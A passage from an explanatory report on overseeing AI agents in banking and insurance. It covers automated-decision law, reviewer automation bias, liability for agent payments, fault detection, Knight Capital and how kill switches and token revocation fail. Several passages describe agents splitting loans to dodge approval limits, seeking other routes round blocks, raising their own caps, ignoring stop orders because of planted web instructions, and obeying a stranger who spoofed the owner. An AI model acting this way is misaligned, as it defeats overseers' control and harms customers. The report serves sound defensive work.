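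Firms may misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment. A bank whose staff approve hundreds of the agent's refusals an hour could easily be in the same position.

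The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had promised a final version for the summer of 2026, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. According to the Mondaq article, a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027. The ICO was also collecting evidence on agents until 20 November. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) quotes the ICO's technology director as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

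### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

All these rules depend on people noticing what the software got wrong. The experimental evidence is mixed, and much of it is discouraging.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

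Explanations may not help people much in catching a model's errors. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

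The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested lending and hiring decisions with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed advice from a discriminatory system as often as advice from a fair one.

Other results are more favourable to reviewers. In three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners at a US child welfare agency where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could consult other information about each family, which probably explains much of the difference.

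None of these studies tested people who review complaints. A complaint reviewer knows that someone disputes the result and usually has new evidence, so deference may be weaker than it was among the radiologists. But the reviewer also works for the organisation that made the decision and may have a long queue. If the bank refuses 5,000 people a day and 2% object, it has 100 cases to review each day, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. With two reviewers, each case would have to be finished in under ten minutes.

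Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a partial remedy in an experiment with 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them give their own answer before they saw its suggestion, but they liked these designs less. The bank could similarly show the reviewer the customer's evidence before the agent's decision. It could also add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

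### Health insurance denials

In the best-known dispute over a vendor's algorithm, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors and cut off nursing care. The tool, developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

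A human signature on a denial doesn't show that the reviewer exercised independent judgment. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. A reviewer with that target could have formal authority to disagree with the algorithm but little freedom to do so.

In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue, partly because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. It also excused the families from first completing Medicare's long appeal process. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced doctors' judgment, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence.

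Federal rules have become more specific since the suit began. Medicare Advantage plans may use an algorithm to help make a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds before the plan issues it, and a different physician must handle the appeal. Since January 2026, plans have also had to give a specific reason when they refuse to approve treatment in advance, and to decide ordinary requests for advance approval within seven days.

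A patient whose nursing care is about to end gets at least two days' notice and can ask an independent organisation for a fast review. The patient can stay during the review, but may have to pay for the extra days if the appeal fails. For patients who can't afford that risk, the decision to end care takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

#### What appeal figures can show

The families' complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate above 90%, because patients win more than nine in ten appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials on appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all denials.

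The health research organisation KFF has published broader figures for Medicare Advantage. In 2023 plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those:

0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 0.096

About 9.6% of all denials were therefore reversed on appeal and 2.1% were upheld. The error rate would be 9.6% if every unappealed denial was correct and 97.9% if they were all wrong. The true figure probably lies well inside that range, because people are more likely to appeal when their case is strong or their doctor helps. Some denials were also reversed because paperwork arrived late, which doesn't mean they were mistakes given the information available at the time. The figures don't separate denials that involved an algorithm from those that didn't.

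An insurer or a bank can get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of undisputed refusals. This would reach people who never complain, though it would not satisfy the British right to human intervention.

### Disputing an agent's payment

When a customer disputes a payment, the first issue is whether the agent had permission to make it. Take the earlier mandate for a washing machine costing no more than £400:

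| What the agent does | Within her authority? | Most useful evidence | Where she starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays £450 | No | Signed mandate | Bank or card issuer |
| Buys a reconditioned machine for £380 | Depends on whether the mandate says "new" | Mandate and her original request | Shop, then card issuer |
| Buys a new but unreliable machine for £390 | Yes | Product description | Shop |
| Pays a fraudster after reading a hidden instruction | Probably not | The agent's record of what it read | Bank or card issuer |

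In the UK, a customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but she should do so as soon as she notices it. The bank then has to prove that she authorised it, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. If the bank can't, it must normally refund her by the end of the next business day.

If she did authorise the payment, she can usually still return an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. She can also ask the card issuer to reclaim the money from the shop's bank if the goods were not as described. If her own bank rejects her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge.

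US customers who share their login are in a weaker position. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a transfer is generally not "unauthorised" if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule does not specify whether software counts as such a person.

No British guidance sets out who should pay when an AI agent exceeds its limit, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds the same gap for agents that order too much, pay the wrong shop or misread an instruction. The loss could fall on any of several parties.

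The customer could be held responsible for what the agent does because she chose it and wrote its instructions. New terms from JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo move in this direction. But she can't inspect the software, and participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) doubted that consumers would understand the mandates they sign.

The banks could pay, as they do under British rules when fraudsters trick customers into sending money. The sending firm reimburses the victim in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm bears half of the reimbursement. Freshfields warns that the bill could be large because agents can make payments so quickly. Some roundtable participants objected that regulated firms would carry the whole burden while technology companies stayed outside the rules. The analogy is also imperfect, because there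 is no fraudster when an agent overspends.

Shops could bear the loss because they decide which agents to admit. The roundtable discussed an agent that has a £200 limit but finds the product for £202. A shop that accepts such an order is taking a risk. If the shop supplied the agent, participants thought it was fairly clear that the shop was responsible. The agent's developer could also pay, through its contracts. Solicitors Journal suggests indemnities that depend on how the model behaves, not only on whether the service is running.

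If an agent exceeds its limit, it is probably best for the bank to refund the customer first and then recover the money from whichever company should have enforced the limit. If the agent makes a poor choice within the limit, it is harder to blame anyone but the customer, since she wanted the agent to choose. The exception is an agent that steers her towards an expensive product because its maker profits. One roundtable participant proposed a duty to act in the consumer's best interests, which would cover that case.

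Clifford Chance reports that participants expected lawsuits soon, including over agents that run up large bills while legitimately pursuing a user's goal. The Treasury has signalled that its reform of payments law will address agents.

### Staff and business partners

Employees have the same data protection rights as customers when software makes decisions about them. In one ICO example, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift. By contrast, a warning for lateness is not an automated decision if a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue it.

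Drivers for ride-hailing companies have already won challenges to automated decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud had been little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. An EU directive that member states must implement by 2 December 2026 entitles platform workers who request a review to a written reply within two weeks.

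An employee who objects to how an agent treats customers has no right to a review under Article 22 if she is not the subject of the decision. The bank employee who noticed the unsound loans at 10:25 was in this position. She could raise the alarm, but no one had to answer her unless the bank's own procedures required it.

Companies can't use the GDPR's rights either, because only individuals hold them. If the bank's agent wrongly rejects a supplier's invoice, the supplier has to rely on its contract. A contract may also bind a party whose software made an expensive mistake. In 2017 a fault caused the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine to execute trades at about 250 times the market price, in favour of the trading firm B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to, because its terms made completed trades irreversible.

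Quoine had also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when its program traded, so the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing it. That approach suits software that always responds the same way to the same input. It would be much harder to apply to two language-model agents negotiating a price, because no programmer decided in advance what either would accept.

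## Detecting harmful activity and deciding to stop it

The customers who received the 100 unsound loans had no reason to challenge them, so the bank itself had to notice the fault, which took 25 minutes. To act sooner, it would have needed a signal that something was wrong and a rule for what to do next.

### Signals and what they catch

The simplest signal is a hard limit, a fixed number that software checks before an action goes ahead. The bank might cap each payout at £500, the total at 60 payouts a minute, and each run of the agent at ten minutes. These limits take little work to add, and an agent can't get past them with a persuasive explanation. But the faulty lending agent would probably have stayed within all three, because it kept making 40 ordinary-looking payouts a minute.

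The bank's gateway would have stopped every unsound loan, including the first, if it had used a more specific rule and refused all payouts where the bureau's code was NO_FILE. But the bank would have had to foresee the mistake to write that rule. It needs broader signals to detect failures that nobody has thought of.

Unusual data access is one warning sign. The Financial Stability Board suggests watching for agents that query databases they don't need for the task, or read more customer data than it requires. A single look at an unrelated customer's file is enough to raise an alarm, but detecting an agent that collects a year of balances one day at a time requires counting its requests.

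Some departures from the task are also visible in a single action, while others show up only across many. A list of permitted tools catches the lending agent the first time it tries to change a customer's address. But if the agent starts ordering second credit reports for 30% of applicants instead of 5%, each order looks reasonable and only the overall rate is unusual.

Complaints arrive late and mostly come from people the agent refused. However, one complaint can contain evidence that no monitoring would find, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

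Other organisations may also notice a fault first. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record industry and academic members discussing how failures spread between firms. An outage at a shared provider could cause trouble that spreads within minutes. Errors that several firms share may build up slowly and show only when the firms compare results. Members suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents, although their views are not Bank policy.

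| Signal | Single bad action | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Value limit | Catches a £5,000 payout | Misses many small payouts unless it also caps the total |
| Volume limit | Misses it | Catches a sudden flood of payouts |
| Time limit | Catches a run that doesn't finish | Misses repeated short runs |
| Data access | Catches a look at an unrelated file | Catches slow collection if someone counts the requests |
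| Departure from the task | Catches use of a forbidden tool | Catches a change in the agent's usual mix of steps |
| Complaints | Catch an error the customer can document | Catch repeated errors, often weeks late |
| Warnings from others | Catch a payee already known for fraud | Catch a fault that affects several of a vendor's clients |

The Board recommends deciding in advance which results are acceptable, which need investigation and which indicate serious trouble. A bank that sets these thresholds after seeing the results can easily set them so that nothing looks wrong.

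### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the lending agent works around the clock and makes 57,600 payouts a day. On a normal day, 1 in 10,000 is wrong. The bank buys a detector that catches 99% of the wrong payouts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payouts | 5.7 | 0.06 | 5.76 |
| Correct payouts | 288 | 57,306 | 57,594 |
| All payouts | 294 | 57,306 | 57,600 |

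About 2% of the alarms (5.7 out of 294) are true. There are 9,999 correct payouts for every wrong one, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate raises far more false alarms than true ones.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the day's alarms take 49 hours, which is a day's work for about six full-time employees. At £30 an hour, the bank would spend £1,470 to stop about £1,425 of wrong payouts, some of which it would have recovered anyway.

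A less sensitive setting might make better use of staff time. If the detector caught 80% of wrong payouts but wrongly flagged only 0.05% of correct ones, it would raise about 33 alarms a day, and 14% of them would be right. Staff could check them all in under six hours, and the bank would miss about one wrong payout a day.

After the faulty update, when one payout in ten is wrong, the detector at its original setting would raise about four alarms a minute, and 96% of them would be right. On a normal day it raises about one every five minutes. The bank can therefore learn much more from a sudden rise in alarms than from any single alarm.

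### Pausing one payout or halting the agent

A single alarm justifies holding a payout for a ten-minute check. There is only a 2% chance that the payout is wrong, but the check inconveniences just one customer, whereas halting the agent for ten minutes would delay 400 loans.

A burst of alarms suggests a common cause that will affect the next payout too. Suppose the bank counts alarms in two-minute blocks, each covering 80 payouts, and automatically halts the agent when a block reaches six alarms. If false alarms occur independently, they would trigger a halt about once a year. After the faulty update, the chance of a halt would be 85% by 10:02 and 98% by 10:04. A halt at 10:04 would prevent about 84 of the 100 unsound loans.

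Those figures are optimistic. False alarms tend to cluster, for instance when a large employer changes its payslip layout, so mistaken halts would be more common. A detector designed around old errors may also miss new kinds.

Whether to halt depends on the cost of halting wrongly and the cost of letting a real fault continue. Suppose a halt drives away two applicants a minute, each worth £30 in profit, while a real fault loses £300 for every minute the agent keeps running. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 60/300, or 20%. After one alarm, the chance is far lower than that. If the bank has one real fault and one mistaken halt a year, half its halts are justified, which is well above 20%, so the six-alarm rule is worth having.

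Some events justify a halt the first time they happen. If the agent tries to widen its own permissions, or its actions stop appearing in the log, the bank can no longer predict or check what it does next. A wrong account number on one application normally justifies only a pause.

A hospital might strike a different balance if an agent passes urgent test results to doctors, because a mistaken halt could delay treatment. It may prefer to let the results through and block the agent's other actions. The Board's draft guidance allows for this, since its "kill switch" ranges from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.

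### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program, even though it had both warnings and limits (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on the system that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they had filled it. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares, without retesting Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it sent smaller orders without stopping.

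Knight Capital's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. These produced more than four million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports four million orders, but in the SEC's account that figure refers to completed trades.

#### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff between about 8:01 and the market's opening an hour and a half later. Each email named the order system and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after trading began.

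At the opening, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. Its positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion, so at a steady pace they would have passed $2 million in under a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, which made them hard to trace.

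Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the problem while the system kept trading. One attempted repair made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It tightened the controls on that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

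Comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it would have exposed the fault quickly. Similarly, the bank could check that each payout matches one approved application.

In the Bank of England minutes, one working group proposes four steps for responding to a failure: identify its type, detect how it shows up, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls prepared in advance to contain it. Knight's experience also suggests that when money is leaving quickly, containment should come before diagnosis.

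#### Where the comparison with agents fails

Knight's system repeated one error an enormous number of times, which a crude volume limit would have caught. An agent can make different, plausible mistakes in different cases while working at a normal pace. If a control blocks one route, an agent may also look for another, which Knight's system could not do.

Knight ran the faulty system itself and could have disconnected it without anyone's help. The bank can block its agent's access, but it can't repair the vendor's software or empty the payment firm's queue.

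The bank's task is easier than Knight's in one respect, because the lending agent makes one payout every second and a half, while Knight made about 1,500 trades a second. A person who spots the fault within a minute can still prevent most of the damage.

### Prior approval, supervision and automatic triggers

If a person had to approve every payout and spent two minutes on each, the bank would need 240 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Each would check 240 payouts a day and find a wrong one about once every 42 working days. Most reviewers would probably start approving payouts out of habit long before then.

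The other two methods need far less work:

| | Prior approval of every payout | Human supervision | Automatic triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Delays every payout by at least two minutes | Reacts minutes after an alarm | Blocks a payout immediately, or reacts to a pattern within minutes |
| Daily workload | 1,920 hours | 49 hours to check alarms | Mainly setting the rules and reviewing halts |
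| Typical error | Approval out of habit | A late response or an ignored alarm | A missed fault that nobody foresaw, or a mistaken halt |

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a person to approve all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". Regulated firms had raised similar doubts in meetings in late 2025, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in cheaper oversight, but the arithmetic for small payouts supports their doubts.

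Supervision alone has the opposite weakness, because people may act too late. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the Financial Stability Board warned in its June draft that the risks from agents can "materialise at great speed". The Board suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. If 2% of the bank's payouts were above that value, checking only those would take about 38 hours of work a day, instead of 1,920 for all payouts.

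The Board strengthened this advice in its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight should also depend on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

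The Board also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an employee would understand that a £500 approval limit also rules out splitting a £900 loan into two payments of £450, but an agent whose goal is to complete the loan might split it. Firms should therefore write triggers that apply to each customer's total.

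Triggers also need to respond to changes in the agent. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Board's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Vendors often make changes at short notice, as members of the Bank's consortium complained in EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

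The bank could therefore hold the first 30 payouts whenever the agent's version number changes. The agent must not make further payouts until those 30 have been checked, which would take one reviewer an hour or ten reviewers six minutes. If one loan in ten is unsound, the chance that all 30 are sound is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the check would probably have found the fault before any money left. It would rarely catch an error that affects one loan in 10,000.

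### Who may order a stop

Human oversight works only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, as the Financial Stability Board puts it. The Board recommends documenting who is responsible at each stage and having staff who didn't design the system monitor it. Designers may be slow to accept that their own work is at fault.

The employee on duty should be able to halt the agent without a manager's permission. If an alarm sounds at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and the manager takes 20 minutes to answer, another 800 payouts worth £200,000 will go out. Restarting the agent should require a second person and some evidence that the fault has gone, because a hasty restart can repeat the damage. If nobody is on duty at night, the bank can set lower limits for those hours and rely on the automatic trigger to halt the agent.

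Staff also need to know that the bank won't punish them for a reasonable mistake. Everyone notices a mistaken halt, but nobody can see the losses that a correct one prevents. On the earlier figures, halting the agent for half an hour without good reason costs £1,800, and letting a real fault run for half an hour costs £9,000. If managers reprimand staff for mistaken halts, staff will let more real faults run.

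A mistaken stop can sometimes do more serious harm. Halting a fraud-detection agent may let fraudulent payments through, and a customer who needs a loan for tomorrow's rent can't wait for an investigation. Such cases need a quicker review of the halt and a person who can take over urgent work.

Each company in the chain can stop only its own part, so the bank shouldn't be the only one with authority to stop the activity. The agent vendor might learn of the misread code from another lender, or the payment firm might notice something odd in its queue. Either should be able to pause its own service and tell the bank at once. The companies also need to agree in advance which warnings oblige the bank to halt its agent and which only require it to investigate.

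A forged warning could shut down the bank's lending, so staff should confirm any warning through a contact they already have. If the warning is serious, the bank can hold new payouts while staff check it. The vendor faces a harder choice because suspending the agent for every client would also interrupt lenders that don't use the affected bureau.

No single firm has the authority to stop a fault that spreads through a whole market. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. An exchange or public authority would have to operate them. Consumer agents could pose a similar problem if thousands of customers' assistants moved deposits from one bank to a single competitor in one afternoon. The bank losing the deposits could halt its own agent but would have no authority over its customers'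 assistants.

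## Stopping an agent and cancelling its access

A decision to halt the lending agent has to take effect everywhere the agent can still cause a payment. *Revocation*, which means cancelling the credentials or permissions an agent uses to act, stops only some of its activity, and no other single measure stops all of it.

### Six places to stop an agent

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it in the lending example | What can continue if nothing else stops |
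|---|---|---|
| Running process | Agent vendor | Tool calls already under way, queued payouts, other agents, a fresh copy of the agent with the same credentials |
| Credentials | The company that issued them | Orders already accepted, credentials derived from the cancelled one, access to systems that don't check for cancellation |
| Tools | Bank, through its gateway to the payment firm | Orders already past the gateway, calls by any other route |
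| Queued work | Payment firm | New orders from the agent |
| Agents it started | Whoever runs them, possibly another company | The original agent, which can start more |
| Receiving organisation | Payment firm | Everything that doesn't involve a payment, such as approving loans and reading files |

The bank should close the gateway first, because every payout passes through it and the bank doesn't need anyone's permission to close it. The bank then has to ask the payment firm to remove the 120 payouts in its queue. The vendor should freeze the process rather than delete it, since an investigator may need what is in its memory.

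*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a controller can wrongly conclude that everything has stopped. An agent puts a message in another company's queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. All three steps succeed, but a program at the other company can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

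In the proposed solution, a central ledger retires the authority behind the task, and every system that can carry out an action installs a barrier against anything that relies on it. The controller also has to account for messages in transit between companies. The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "can't tell", and a system that doesn't respond counts as "can't tell".

In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action the agent had already scheduled went through in both runs that used only cancellation. It also went through when the ledger retired the authority but no barrier was in place. The barrier blocked it in both runs that had one. There were only a few runs, on a test system with no outside companies. In practice, the payment firm would have to build the barrier, or at least report what was still in its queue.

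### Cancelled runs that finish anyway

Even the most basic stop, cancelling the agent's current run, can fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks (ready-made software for building agents), including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In every one, at least one form of cancellation let an action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

The usual cause of a failed stop was a tool running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. Three of the frameworks stopped a tool cleanly when it was written in Python's asynchronous style, but the JavaScript version of LangGraph did not stop even asynchronous tools. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote one tool, and the employee pressing the button cannot see that.

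Pausing for approval has a similar weakness. Suppose the lending agent asks a person to approve a £600 loan and, in the same step, emails the customer the contract. The framework holds the payout but sends the email, so the customer has a contract even if the reviewer refuses the loan. Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that support approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

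It is less clear how often this happens in normal use. Language models triggered the fault in 215 of 1,200 live runs, but Khan had written those tasks to make it possible. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

Khan also built a gate outside the agent that every action must pass through. It blocked all the failures in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. Like the bank's gateway, it works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

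### Why the agent's cooperation is not enough

An employee who types "stop" into the agent's chat window may not stop it immediately, or at all. The agent may be waiting for a tool and not read the message for several minutes. It may also misunderstand the instruction, or a hidden instruction on a web page may have told it to ignore any order to stop. Zhu and Wang point out that cancelling a task under MCP, or under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is also only a request.

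An agent may also obey someone who has no authority over it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. If the lending agent decided for itself whose orders to obey, a customer might be able to shut down the bank's lending.

*The Law of Stop* therefore argues that a stop must rely on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or get round. In the lending example, the employee would send the order to the gateway, which would check the employee's identity and then refuse the agent's payouts. The agent wouldn't have to understand the order or even receive it.

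The limits need the same protection as the switch. *Response to Consultation*, fraud specialist Stephen T's reply to the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, recommends enforcing spending caps and lists of permitted payees outside the model. Any change to these limits should be as visible as a breach, because a cap doesn't restrain an agent that can quietly raise it. The caps also have to cover every payment channel. If the bank limits only card payments, an agent can still send the money by bank transfer.

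Some hardware and software makers now sell controls of this kind. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell software issues new credentials whenever it restarts an agent's *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, and the old credentials stop working. NVIDIA also has a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, and claims that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. Such a quarantine would help the vendor, which runs the lending agent, but would not remove anything from the payment firm's queue.

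### Expiry, revocation and live checks

A token expires without anyone having to act, and the receiving company can check the expiry time without contacting the issuer. But the token works until it expires, and renewals can extend it, so the bank has to block renewals when it orders the halt.

Since 2013, OAuth has had a standard, RFC 7009, for cancelling a token before it expires. The program that holds the token can tell the authorisation server that it no longer needs the token, for example when a user logs out. This is of limited use in an emergency, because that program is the one the bank is trying to stop. The bank's own staff need a way to cancel tokens on the server.

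Cancelling a token on the authorisation server is still not enough if the receiving company checks only the token's signature and expiry time, because cancellation changes neither. RFC 7662, a 2015 standard, lets the receiver ask the authorisation server whether a token is still active. If the receiver asks before every action, the cancellation takes effect at the next one. Many systems save the answer briefly to reduce traffic, and an answer saved for ten seconds can delay the stop by up to ten seconds.

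*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a kill switch that works in a similar way, whose state is checked every time the agent requests authorisation. The check has to be fast because it is part of every request. A bank making 40 payouts a minute can easily accommodate it, but the delay may be a problem for a trading firm that sends thousands of orders a second.

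Live checking also makes the receiver depend on the server that answers the checks. If that server fails, the payment firm can refuse every payout, which blocks even an agent that is working properly, or accept every payout, which lets a stopped agent continue. Refusing payouts is usually safer, since a customer who waits an hour can still get the loan.

### Telling other companies about a revocation

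The bank can cancel the tokens it issued, but it has to ask the payment firm or the bureau to cancel any account held there. A phone call to do this may take longer than the rest of the work of stopping the agent.

Two technical standards could speed this up. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, finalised in 2025, lets one organisation send another a signed message about a security event, such as the end of a session. The receiver decides how to respond, so the bank and the payment firm would still have to agree that the message means "stop paying". Global Token Revocation goes further by letting one organisation ask another's server to cancel all of a user's tokens. It was still a draft when *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on gateways between agents and their tools, cited it.

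The payment firm's confirmation that it has received the message doesn't prove that payouts have stopped. The bank should ask the firm to reply again once it has applied the change, and to include the number of the last payout it accepted.

Such messages also need to identify the agent in a way the receiver recognises. If the lending agent uses the bank's general account at the payment firm, the firm can stop the agent only by stopping every payment the bank makes, including staff wages. The bank should therefore give the agent a separate account at each company, even if sharing one account would be simpler.

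#### Agents that other agents started

If an agent has delegated work to other agents, cancelling its token may leave theirs valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contractual system in which revoking one agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. Each company that accepts the credentials would have to take part.

However, cancelling everything below the first agent can stop work that should continue. Suppose the document agent that checks the customer's income also works for her mortgage broker. If she withdraws her permission from the shopping assistant, the document agent should stop working on the loan but carry on with the mortgage.

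*VERA* (2026) sets out what a system would need to do to cancel an agent's access. It has to identify the particular delegation that someone has withdrawn, rather than a whole agent. An agent stays active if it has another valid source of authority. Otherwise it loses its access, even if another company runs it. Receiving companies should be able to check this from signed evidence they already hold.

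Zhu and Wang add that an agent in this position must switch explicitly to the remaining authority. Otherwise the document agent might finish the loan check using its permission to work on the mortgage.

### A lower limit that never reaches the agent

A company can change an agent's authority on its own system without affecting what the agent does. For example, the purchasing agent mentioned at the start missed the cut in its limit from $20,000 to $10,000. In the full example from Reid and colleagues, server maintenance had stretched the negotiation over several days, and the agent did not recheck its limit in that time.

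If the agent then agrees a price of $15,000, that price is within the old limit but $5,000 over the new one. The company had days to correct its mistake and did so in time, but no step in the purchase process checked for the correction. A token that expired sooner would not necessarily have helped, since the agent could have renewed its access without rechecking the limit.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation just before it commits to the deal. They also propose that both agents first send a structured statement of the terms for their owners to review. The check belongs at this point because an owner can change their mind without consequences until the agent commits. Afterwards, the seller may ship the goods or turn away other buyers.

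Reid and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final. The payment firm's three-minute hold is a short version of this. A day might be reasonable for a server order, although a seller with limited stock may charge more for the uncertainty.

### How much gets through before the stop

The number of actions an agent completes after a fault begins is roughly:

actions per minute × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

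Propagation time is how long the halt takes to reach the system that can enforce it. Suppose that the bank has no gateway, and the lending agent sends its orders straight to the payment firm with a token. Staff take 6 minutes to detect the fault and 4 to decide on a halt, when the token is valid for 15 more minutes:

40 × (6 + 4 + 15) = 1,000 payouts

At £250 each, that is £250,000. If the bank can cancel the token in ten seconds, or one-sixth of a minute, the figure is:

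40 × (6 + 4 + 1/6) ≈ 407 payouts

That is about £102,000. Staff who decide to halt the agent at 10:10 using the slow method get the same result as staff who notice nothing until 10:25 but can block it immediately.

| Method | Propagation time | Payouts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a token with 15 minutes left | 15 minutes | 1,000 | £250,000 |
| Wait for a token with 5 minutes left | 5 minutes | 600 | £150,000 |
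| Cancel the token | 10 seconds | 407 | £102,000 |
| Check every payout live | Almost none | 400 | £100,000 |

If every token lasts 15 minutes and the halt comes at a random moment, the token will have 7.5 minutes left on average, long enough for 700 payouts. The bank should still plan for 15 minutes, because it can't choose when the fault occurs.
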